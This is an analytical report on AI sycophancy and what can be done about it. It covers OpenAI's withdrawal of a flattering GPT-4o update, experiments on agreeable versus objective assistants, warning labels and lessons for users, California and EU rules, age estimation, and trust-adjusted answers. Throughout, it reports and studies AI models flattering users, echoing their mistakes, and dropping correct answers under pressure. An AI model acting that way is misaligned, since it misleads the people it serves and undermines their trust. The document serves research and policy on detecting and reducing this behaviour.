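Uniform measures can be applied without working out which users are at risk. A company can make its assistant less agreeable or warn all its users about flattery, and schools can teach people how to deal with it. The evidence favours changing the assistant, although users tend to like the result less. Warnings and short lessons have changed what people think or know about AI more reliably than how they use its advice.

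### How OpenAI withdrew its update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how quickly a change to an assistant reaches everyone. By OpenAI's account, it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The repair reached ChatGPT's users, then 500 million a week, whether or not they had noticed the flattery. This matters because most of the students in Bo and colleagues' study never noticed the flattery they received.

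The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user trial mentioned earlier.

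In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. It also planned to offer several personalities, arguing that no single default could suit everyone. This plan may work against the other measures, because users who enjoy flattery could choose a personality that flatters them.

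Outsiders can't easily tell what developers now do about sycophancy. LaMontagne reports that some offer a menu of personality settings, but that users must still do much to reduce it themselves, for instance by asking for franker answers. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers in that article, sees little transparency about how developers adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

### More accurate but less trusted

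In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain tested how much instructions alone could change GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave one version no special instructions. They instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They instructed two other versions to be mildly or extremely agreeable.

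The ordinary version was already sycophantic. Across three sets of survey questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, whereas a model unaffected by those views would average about 50%. Larger and newer models may do better, since Jiang and colleagues found that more capable models reversed their verdicts less often.

The table compares the four versions on two tests. The first was a set of general knowledge questions with no sign of what the user thought. In the second, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for wrong ones.

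| Version | Correct without pressure | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Extremely agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns come from different questions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The instructions barely affected the model's knowledge but greatly affected whether it kept a correct answer.

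Real users rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to one of the four versions, and each person discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week. Besides the loss of trust mentioned earlier (0.52 points on a five-point scale), the objective version scored 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. Participants could not base their trust on the objective version's accuracy, because they discussed matters of opinion and its accuracy was measured in separate tests. They rated it lower because they disliked its manner or its disagreement, not because they knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant.

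Neither agreeable version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. A company might therefore gain little approval by adding flattery to a model like this one, but lose some by removing it.

Lower trust could cancel out the gain in accuracy if it made users reject more corrections. Suppose users start out mistaken and are corrected only if the assistant holds to the correct answer and they accept it. The objective version held to the correct answer 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. Users would have to become about 27% less willing to accept corrections (59.6/81.9 ≈ 0.73) before the objective version corrected fewer of them. The average trust rating fell by about 12%, from 4.26 to 3.73. Ratings do not translate directly into willingness to take advice, but the policy discussions showed no sign of a large loss of influence. People changed their opinion ratings in 36%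 of discussions with the objective version and 38% with the ordinary one.

The objective version may also have reduced overconfidence. People became less confident of their opinion in 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% with the ordinary version. This result is tentative because the overall difference between the four versions was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Less confidence is also not always an improvement on questions of policy. In a separate study, 198 people got feedback on their emails from one of the four versions, and the final emails were of similar quality across versions.

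Half of Naveed and Fain's participants said they used AI daily, but the researchers do not report whether frequent and occasional users reacted differently. They measured trust only after the discussions. With about 50 people per version, they could in any case have detected only very large differences between groups.

### Separating praise from agreement

The objective version had instructions both to skip unnecessary praise and to disagree when appropriate, so either instruction could have reduced trust in it. Sun and Wang (2026) varied the two separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either took their side or kept presenting both sides, and that either praised them or used a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, including whether it seemed to be pretending to please them.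 The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

| | Took the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing made the chatbot seem less authentic if it also gave praise, and more authentic if it didn't. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but judging by the published standard errors, either effect on its own could be due to chance.

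The evidence on trust is less direct. In Sun and Wang's statistical model, people who found the chatbot authentic trusted it more, which implies that agreement raised trust on its own but lowered it when combined with praise. But praise also made the chatbot seem more like a person, and agreement made people less irritated with it. Both effects were associated with higher trust. Participants rated all these things in the same questionnaire, so one good or bad impression could have affected every answer.

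If the pattern is real, a company that removed only the compliments could make matters worse, because its assistant would still agree with users' mistakes and users would find the agreement more convincing. A warm assistant that presents both sides looks more promising, because people found it nearly as authentic as the neutral one that agreed with them (4.03 and 4.09). Perhaps the objective version in Naveed and Fain's experiment lost trust partly because it was curt. Neither experiment included a warm assistant that also held firm on facts, so this remains a guess.

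Another approach changes how the assistant handles the user's opinion without changing the assistant's tone. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues report that sycophancy fell when a model turned the user's statement into a question before answering. "My sister overreacted" would become "Did my sister overreact?" This worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

Sun and Wang asked participants before the conversation about their familiarity with AI and attitudes towards it, but used the answers only to adjust their averages. The experiments described earlier give better evidence on who gains from a less agreeable assistant. Prior trust made no detectable difference in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that frequent users might gain more than occasional ones.

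A change to one assistant affects only the people who keep using it. Many people picked the sycophantic assistant when Ibrahim and colleagues offered a choice, so if only one company made the change, the users who most enjoy flattery might leave for a competitor.

### Three warnings

Labels leave the assistant as it is and try to change how people listen to it. In their warning-label experiment of June 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering version of GPT-4o like the one in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

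- The basic label told them that the chatbot was an AI and not a human.
- The sycophancy label added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact label added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which people learned that an AI had written their advice. The other two labels made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. The table shows the effect of each label compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the effects on people's judgement.

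| Label | Moral trust | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No clear change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.18 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | −0.16 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warnings do not reduce the assistant's influence. Their evidence for this is stronger for willingness to repair than for feeling in the right. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about and decided to call a label ineffective only if its interval excluded a benefit that large. For willingness to repair, the basic and impact labels met this standard, and the sycophancy label narrowly missed it. For feeling in the right, neither explicit warning met it.

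The fall in trust was small. The explicit warnings could have reduced people's feeling of being in the right by as much as they reduced moral trust, since those changes in trust, −0.18 and −0.16, both lie inside the intervals. Pooling the two explicit warnings gives an effect of about −0.085, with a range from roughly −0.18 to 0.01, so a slight benefit is quite plausible.

Any reduction from a warning would be small. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as in the experiments on imaginary conflicts, a warning would lower them by 0.3 points on the seven-point scale at the most favourable end of the intervals. Flattery and criticism produced ratings about one point apart in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, so a warning might close at most a third of that gap, with a best estimate of about a seventh.

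A warning may do little because, like distrust in general, it does not tell users what the assistant left out. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Flattery may work by making people feel understood by the chatbot, and the labels did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

The warnings could still help if they led people to use the chatbot less and so hear less flattery, even though the flattery they did hear would affect them about as much as it would have without a warning. People who had seen an explicit warning were slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions, by 0.11–0.15 standard deviations, but the experiment recorded only their intentions, not their later use.

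Nobody has shown whether labels work better for some people than for others. The researchers recorded participants' age and familiarity with AI but report no results by either, and they did not measure trust before the conversation. By the method used earlier for personal conflicts, researchers would need about 12,500 participants to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between trusting and sceptical people in the effect of a single label.

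### Inoculation and training

Lessons could do more than labels because they can teach people what to do about flattery. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes lessons based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. He argued that people who meet a weakened argument against their views learn to resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. The paper would apply this to AI by letting people experience an assistant's failures instead of just reading about them. It cites a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos on manipulative techniques such as scapegoating. Viewers got better at recognising those techniques, and each view cost about five cents.

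McGuire designed inoculation to help people defend their beliefs against attack, whereas a flattered user needs to become more willing to question their beliefs. The YouTube videos are a closer model, since they taught people to recognise a technique whichever side used it. But recognising sycophancy may not be enough to protect users. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

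Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson aimed directly at sycophancy. The 60 participants had little experience with chatbots and an average age of 50. They ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the lesson and twice after.

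Everyone watched a short video that introduced AI and mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing clear requests. The other learned to watch for agreement and to counter it by leaving their assumptions out of requests and asking for criticism and evidence.

People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, because GPT-4o tended to repeat their mistakes. Relative to the other group, the special lesson cut the odds that GPT-4o would put a wrong item exactly where the user had put it by about three-quarters. But GPT-4o was no less likely to include the wrong items somewhere in its list, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

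Even the reduction in copying may be partly due to chance. The group that got the special lesson started out copying GPT-4o's ranking of the wrong items more than the other group did, so some of its improvement on this related measure could be a return to normal. Both groups had also heard about sycophancy in the first video, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of a general lesson. Koyuturk and colleagues report no comparison by trust, age or experience, and 60 people would have been too few to make one.

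The lesson required people to remember to hide their opinions every time they asked for help. An assistant that turns users' statements into questions, as in Dubois and colleagues' method, would have much the same effect for people who had never had the lesson.

Other lessons have covered AI's mistakes in general. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly chose some final-year high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that share. According to a University of Warwick summary, students who had read the text also ignored more of the correct suggestions. The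 text seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT's suggestions but no better at telling which were correct.

A longer workshop had better results. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* describes a study of 116 middle-school pupils, 76 of whom attended a two-hour session that covered sycophancy along with other failures. In later science tasks, 59% of the trained pupils asked follow-up questions to get better answers, compared with 28% of the rest. The trained pupils also judged more accurately whether the AI was right. Pupils' confidence about AI did not predict how well they used it. Because the workshop covered many things, the study can't show whether the part on sycophancy helped.

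Knowing more about AI also does not necessarily make people feel better able to resist it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had role-played the training of a language model scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). Most of the gain came from questions about data, programming and how AI works. The two groups hardly differed on the questions about recognising AI persuasion and its influence. None of these studies of general lessons appears to have compared sceptical with trusting people, or younger with older adults.

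### What lower trust would cost

Warnings and lessons that make people generally more suspicious affect how they respond to good advice as well as bad. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, found that those who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. In experiments by Peters and Scharlau, summarised by the German research centre TRR 318, people classified images with advice from an AI that became less reliable over time. Encouraging distrust did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

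Some arithmetic shows when general suspicion pays. Take questions with two possible answers, on which the assistant contradicts the user, so that exactly one of them is right. Let p be the share of these disagreements in which the assistant is right. If suspicion makes people switch to its answer less often, then

loss of correct answers = fall in switching × (2p − 1)

Suppose the assistant is right in 80% of disagreements (p = 0.8), and people switch to its answer in 10 fewer of every 100. On average, they miss eight corrections and avoid two mistakes, so they lose six correct answers overall. Suspicion improves accuracy only if the assistant is wrong in more than half of the disagreements. In Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment, where the AI was right in 62% of disagreements, people would lose 2.4 correct answers per 100 disagreements from the same fall in switching.

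When the assistant agrees with a user, the user has no reason to switch answers, so suspicion has no switch to prevent. Suspicion might still lead the user to check a mistaken answer elsewhere, which would help. But its most direct effect is to make users less likely to accept the assistant's corrections, which a sycophantic assistant already offers too rarely.

Research on conspiracy theories suggests that making an assistant less agreeable has only a modest downside when it gives evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied an AI that did almost the opposite of flattering its users. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and the AI argued against it with facts tailored to their reasons. In the most recent experiment, their belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated subject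 with an AI.

This research offers one of the best available tests of whether trust changes the effect of a corrective conversation. It pools three experiments with 2,594 people, who rated their trust in new AI technologies before researchers randomly assigned their conversations. The corrective conversation reduced belief by a further 2.13 points (95% interval 1.09 to 3.16) for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. Among people one standard deviation below average in trust, it still reduced belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. Age made no detectable difference in the one experiment for which Costello and colleagues report a test.

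If trust itself causes the difference, a campaign that lowered everyone's trust by half a point would make these conversations about one point less effective. Trusting people may differ from sceptics in other ways, so the actual loss of effectiveness could be smaller or larger. In another experiment, warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect, although the experiment could reliably detect only a reduction of more than half. Removing facts and reasoned arguments weakened the effect far more. An AI instructed to persuade without them reduced belief by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual version.

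Trust may matter more when people cannot judge the evidence for themselves. In the puzzles that Jones and colleagues used, for example, the model's record strongly affected how many students it persuaded. A family quarrel may fall between such puzzles and questions where people can judge the evidence. The assistant has no independent facts about the sister, but it can raise a point that the user recognises as fair, and even a sceptic might then reconsider.

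The conspiracy experiments also suggest that both trusting users and sceptics would benefit if assistants corrected people more often. Trusting users would probably gain somewhat more, because they take more notice of corrections. A warning that lowered trust in the same assistant would slightly reduce the benefit.

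## Measures aimed at particular users: minors and people who trust too much

A measure aimed at particular users can be much stricter than one that applies to everyone. So far, legislators and companies have aimed such measures mainly at children, and most of the rules have little to do with an assistant agreeing too readily. Researchers have also tried adjusting an AI's answers to how much an adult trusts it. This reduced mistakes, but the researchers had to keep asking people how much they trusted the AI, and their attempts to infer it did poorly.

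### Teenagers' use and trust

In the Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, 64% of American teenagers aged 13–17 said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they did so daily. Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72% had tried an AI companion.

Half of the teenagers surveyed by Common Sense Media said they did not trust the information or advice that AI companions give. Trust was more common among 13–14-year-olds (27%) than 15–17-year-olds (20%). Teenagers therefore can't be treated as a single high-trust group, just as older adults can't be treated as a low-trust one.

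Teenagers who are sceptical of AI may still rely on it. In the maths experiment in the previous section, final-year high-school students adopted about half of ChatGPT's wrong suggestions. But that experiment had no adult group, and none of the flattery experiments described earlier tested under-18s, so these experiments cannot show whether flattery changes teenagers' minds more than adults'.

The case for protecting children rests mostly on other grounds. OpenAI justifies its rules for teenagers by citing differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and manage emotions. In the harm formula, some of these differences might increase teenagers' susceptibility, and others the severity of the consequences of bad advice. A child is also less free than an adult to leave a situation that bad advice has made worse, such as a feud with a parent.

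### California's two laws

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. It could include a general assistant, because it depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it.

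Under SB 243, a company that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. At least every three hours, it must remind the user of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. The law has no rule about agreement or flattery, and its reminders resemble the basic label that had no detectable effect on adults' judgement in the warning-label experiment.

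A newer California law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, does mention flattery. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. From July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

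Other parts of the same list bear on sycophancy. Companies must try to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, or discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult. The rule about claiming to understand the child may be particularly relevant, because feeling understood seemed to matter so much in the three-week experiment with adults.

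None of these rules clearly covers unwarranted agreement. Suppose a boy describes a quarrel with his sister, and the chatbot replies in a flat tone that she was being unreasonable. The reply does not praise him, so the company might be complying with the law even if the reply is one-sided. In the number-rule and economic experiments, one-sided content seemed to matter more than praise. A court could read "flattery" broadly enough to include agreement, but the text does not require that reading.

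An earlier draft may have been broader. A June 2026 analysis for the California Legislature summarised it as requiring measures against "overly sycophantic responses", which could more easily have included agreement. The narrower wording is easier to audit, because an auditor can see praise in a single reply. The auditor would need some idea of what the chatbot would have said to someone with the opposite view to recognise unwarranted agreement.

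Adam's Law also limits a child's use of a companion chatbot, by default, to at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and prevents the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Over three weeks, the daily limit would allow at most 42 hours of conversation, compared with the 300 hours that Allan Brooks spent on his supposed mathematical discovery. But Brooks was an adult, so the law would not have protected him. The daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child who reaches it could switch to a competitor's.

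Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue over failures to take the required measures, including those on flattery, but only if the child suffered actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress. That threshold would probably exclude much of the harm the experiments found, such as being less willing to apologise to a friend. Independent audits are not required until 2029, and until 2032 only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must have them.

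There may be a short gap between the two laws. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without giving a date, so the deletion would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties do not begin until July.

### Children only, or everyone

Adam's Law lets companies either determine users' ages and apply the protections only to children, or apply the main protections to everyone. Under the second option, the time and memory limits would stay in place unless the company actually knew that a user was an adult.

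Many companies will probably prefer to determine users' ages rather than apply both measures to everyone. Adults might not miss excessive praise, but a one-hour limit on every conversation would seriously inconvenience them. Because the law combines the two measures, treating all users alike is less attractive to companies than it would be under a rule on flattery alone. A company that determines ages could still voluntarily reduce flattery for all its users.

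### The European ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if a system's purpose or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

This ban protects some adults as well as children, and it applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. But it does not mention flattery or agreement, and its conditions would be hard to prove for ordinary sycophancy. An assistant that flatters everyone alike may not be exploiting anyone's age or disability, and becoming surer that one was right in a quarrel may not count as significant harm. High trust is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, so the ban would not cover someone who trusts an assistant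 too much for a reason unrelated to them. A neighbouring ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques protects everyone, but it also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

### ChatGPT's version for teenagers

OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The company automatically moves users into this version if they say they are aged 13–17 or if its software estimates they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The rules bar ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. They also restrict material on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders.

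The announcement contains no rule about flattery or agreement specifically for teenagers, although OpenAI's general rules for its models have prohibited sycophancy toward any user since 2025. OpenAI's new tests for under-18s cover areas such as violence, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, but the announcement does not mention a test of sycophancy. A teenager who asked about a quarrel might therefore get much the same advice as an adult.

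Some features could reduce unwarranted agreement indirectly. For example, a study mode asks teenagers guiding questions as they work through a problem, and the assistant can suggest it when someone seems to want a shortcut. The questions may expose a student's algebra error, but they would help less with a dispute that has no agreed solution.

### Errors in estimating age

OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from their behaviour. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the user is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and their stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the version with more protections. Adults placed there by mistake can confirm their age with a selfie through Persona, an outside company.

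The document does not give an error rate. The best available figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI may have improved the system since. It had earlier acknowledged in *Building towards age prediction* that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle.

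That figure describes only one kind of error. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that a service has 100 million users, of whom 8 million are under 18. If its system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, then

minors who get the adult version = 0.12 × 8 million = 0.96 million

adults who get the teenage version = 0.05 × 92 million = 4.6 million

The other 7.04 million minors get the teenage version. The system classifies 95% of adults correctly, but adults outnumber minors by so much that the misclassified 5% make up about 40% of the people using the teenage version. Choosing the teenage version in doubtful cases misses fewer minors but misplaces more adults.

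Some adults whom the system misclassified have already objected to handing over more personal details to correct the mistake, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that estimates can also change, so someone correctly classified as an adult may later be moved to the teenage version.

How much these errors matter depends on how the versions differ. An adult whom OpenAI wrongly bars from romantic role play loses something they wanted. If the only difference were that the teenage version disagreed more often when a user was wrong, an adult mistaken for a teenager might be better off, while a child mistaken for an adult would get the flattering version.

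California may reduce the need to guess users' ages. Adam's Law relies first on a separate state law under which apps request a user's age range from the device's operating system or the app store. That age range could still be wrong, for instance if a child uses a parent's phone.

### Answers adjusted to trust

Some legislators also worry about adults. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on pausing chats in a crisis, argues that sycophantic companions can create strong attachment and trust, especially in vulnerable people. A user's age or medical history may not reveal trust created by flattery, so a measure aimed at trust itself would have to track changes in that trust.

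*Adjust for Trust*, by Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason of the University of Southern California, tested such a measure. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. After learning the correct answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

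In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI and controlled its accuracy. Even at its best, it was right only 71% of the time, so people needed to accept some answers and reject others. A person's latest trust rating helped predict what they would do when they next disagreed with the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

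Srinivasan and Thomason then changed what people saw according to their latest rating:

- If trust was below 5, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer.
- If trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong.

When people's trust was low, supporting explanations increased the accuracy of their final answers by 10–19%, depending on the task. Reasons for doubt increased it by 8–20% when trust was high.

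The researchers also tried the method with a real language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, on the science questions. The table covers questions on which people at first disagreed with the model.

| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

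Only 30 people used each version, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The explanations could also have changed people's later trust, in which case the moments of high trust in one group may have come from rather different people than those in the other. Comparing all disagreements, at every level of trust, largely avoids this problem. In that comparison, adding reasons for doubt still helped in almost every case, but less.

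The experiments provide a rare direct comparison of a targeted measure with a uniform one, and the targeted one worked better. Reasons for doubt were less useful when the simulated AI gave them with every answer than when it gave them only at moments of high trust. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw reasons for doubt than if they never saw them. Giving supporting explanations every time made doctors less accurate overall. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine reasons for doubt less closely when they always see them, and that constant supporting explanations expose people to many misleading ones.

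When people trusted the AI too much, making them wait ten seconds before their final answer also helped, as they accepted wrong advice less often. When trust was low, a ten-second message claiming that the AI was thinking did not help. The AI was doing no extra thinking, so a company using such a message would also be deceiving its users.

These results do not show that the method would work against sycophancy. The analysis left out questions on which the AI agreed with a person's first answer, because people then almost always kept it, but those are the cases in which a sycophantic assistant causes harm. An assistant could respond to high trust by explaining why both it and the user might be wrong, which would supply some of the reasons for doubt that flattery leaves out. The experiments did not test this, and most people asking about a quarrel would not learn the correct answer afterwards.

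### Finding trusting users without asking them

Asking users to rate their trust after every reply would soon become tiresome, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate it from the record of each session, including how often the AI had recently been right and how confident it had been. Their best estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings people gave, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

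The estimates were poor at identifying the moments that called for a response. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of real cases a method finds with the share of its flagged cases that are real. A perfect score is 1. The best score was just under 0.50 for high trust and exactly 0.50 for low trust. A method would score 0.50 if it found half of the high-trust moments and half of the moments it flagged were wrong.

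A company could do better by looking at what users write. Phrases like "you know better than me", which Anthropic's researchers treated as a sign of deference, may be more informative than a record of right and wrong answers. But extreme deference is rare, so even a fairly accurate detector could produce many false alarms, as in the earlier example about psychosis. And how much people say they trust an AI is an imperfect guide to how much it influences them, as the experiment on everyday moral dilemmas showed.

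Another option is to look for sycophantic replies instead of susceptible users. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on replies from models that had or had not reversed their verdict to suit a user. On average, the best detector rated a sycophantic reply higher than an honest one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT and Gemini models, even the best detectors scored only about 65%, and performance dropped on models that were not in the training data.

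These detectors were given only the reply, but a developer also has the question and can run the model again. The developer could ask the same question without the user's opinion and compare the two answers, much as Jiang and colleagues did to create their data. This would take more computing time, but the developer would not need to guess anyone's age or level of trust. It would work less well when a user gives a one-sided account of a quarrel, because the account would still be slanted after the stated opinion was removed.

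### Privacy, stigma and choice

Estimating someone's trust means recording how they respond to advice, and perhaps how lonely or deferential they seem. A company could use the same record to identify the users who are easiest to persuade. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that others could use such estimates to manipulate people, and they urge developers to tell users when an assistant is estimating their trust. Adam's Law forbids companies from using personal information from children's chats to target advertising at them, but it doesn't give adults the same protection.

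People may feel insulted if they learn that an assistant argues with them more than with others because it has classified them as too trusting. Some might turn the adjustment off or move to a more agreeable competitor. An older person might reasonably object even more if the company had judged by age alone, because age predicts trust only weakly. Hiding the adjustment would avoid the insult, but users would not know why their assistant behaved differently from other people's.

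Measures that respond to a user's trust at a given moment carry less stigma than a lasting label. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the same person could get a supporting explanation for one question and reasons for doubt a few questions later, because the assistant responded to how much they trusted it at that moment, without having to classify them. This approach also fits the evidence that trust varies with the task and with an assistant's last mistake.

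Personality settings avoid these problems by letting users choose, but the people who choose a franker assistant may not be the ones who most need it. A trusting user who has never noticed an assistant's flattery has little reason to look for a setting that removes it. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice of assistants, most picked the sycophantic one, and those who picked the challenging one may already have been wary.

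Companies could let users choose an assistant's tone, such as warm or brisk, without changing the honesty or substance of its answers. This would give people much of what they want from personality settings, although some want agreement and would be disappointed.

### When targeting is worth it

Targeting spares most users a measure they may not need, but it misses some who do need it. The earlier example, in which 30% of users had high trust and suffered about 53% of the harm, shows how to weigh these effects. Suppose a measure halves the harm to anyone it reaches, and a targeted version reaches 70% of high-trust users and, by mistake, 20% of the rest. All of these numbers are invented.

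share of users treated = 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.35

share of harm removed = 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.527 + 0.2 × 0.473) ≈ 0.232

The targeted version treats 35% of users and removes about 23% of all harm. A uniform version treats everyone and removes 50%.

Now let c be the cost to each treated user, including annoyance and lost convenience, in units of the average harm per user. If c is 0.2, for example, the measure costs a treated user a fifth as much as flattery harms the average user. The net benefit, averaged over all users, is

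uniform: 0.5 − c

targeted: 0.232 − 0.35c

Targeting is better than the uniform measure if 0.232 − 0.35c > 0.5 − c, which means c > 0.268/0.65, or about 0.41. It is better than doing nothing if 0.232 − 0.35c > 0, which means c < 0.232/0.35, or about 0.66. So targeting is the best option only when c is between about 0.41 and 0.66. Below that range it is better to treat everyone, and above it, to treat no one.

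The range is narrow because the targeting is not very selective. The people it reaches suffer about 1.32 times the average harm, and the people it misses still suffer 0.83 times the average. Halving the harm therefore spares each person in the first group 0.66 times the average harm and each person in the second 0.41 times, which gives the two limits.

This calculation assumes that identifying the users has no downside. But a company would have to examine everyone's behaviour to decide whom to treat, so all users would lose some privacy. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time, either by adding a small loss from screening for every user or by making harm to high-trust users five times as serious, as in the earlier example.

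| Assumption | Targeting is best when c is between |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.41 and 0.66 |
| Screening costs every user 0.05 | 0.49 and 0.52 |
| Harm to high-trust users is five times as serious | 0.29 and 0.89 |

A screening cost of 0.05 times the average harm almost eliminates the case for targeting, and at about 0.06 targeting is never the best choice. The case for targeting is stronger when the harm is more serious, because high-trust users then bear 85% of the total and missing the others matters less.

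The calculation also assumes that the measure works equally well for everyone it reaches. Targeting trusting users would remove more harm than calculated if they respond more to correction, as they did in the conspiracy experiments, and less if they resent being singled out and switch to another assistant.

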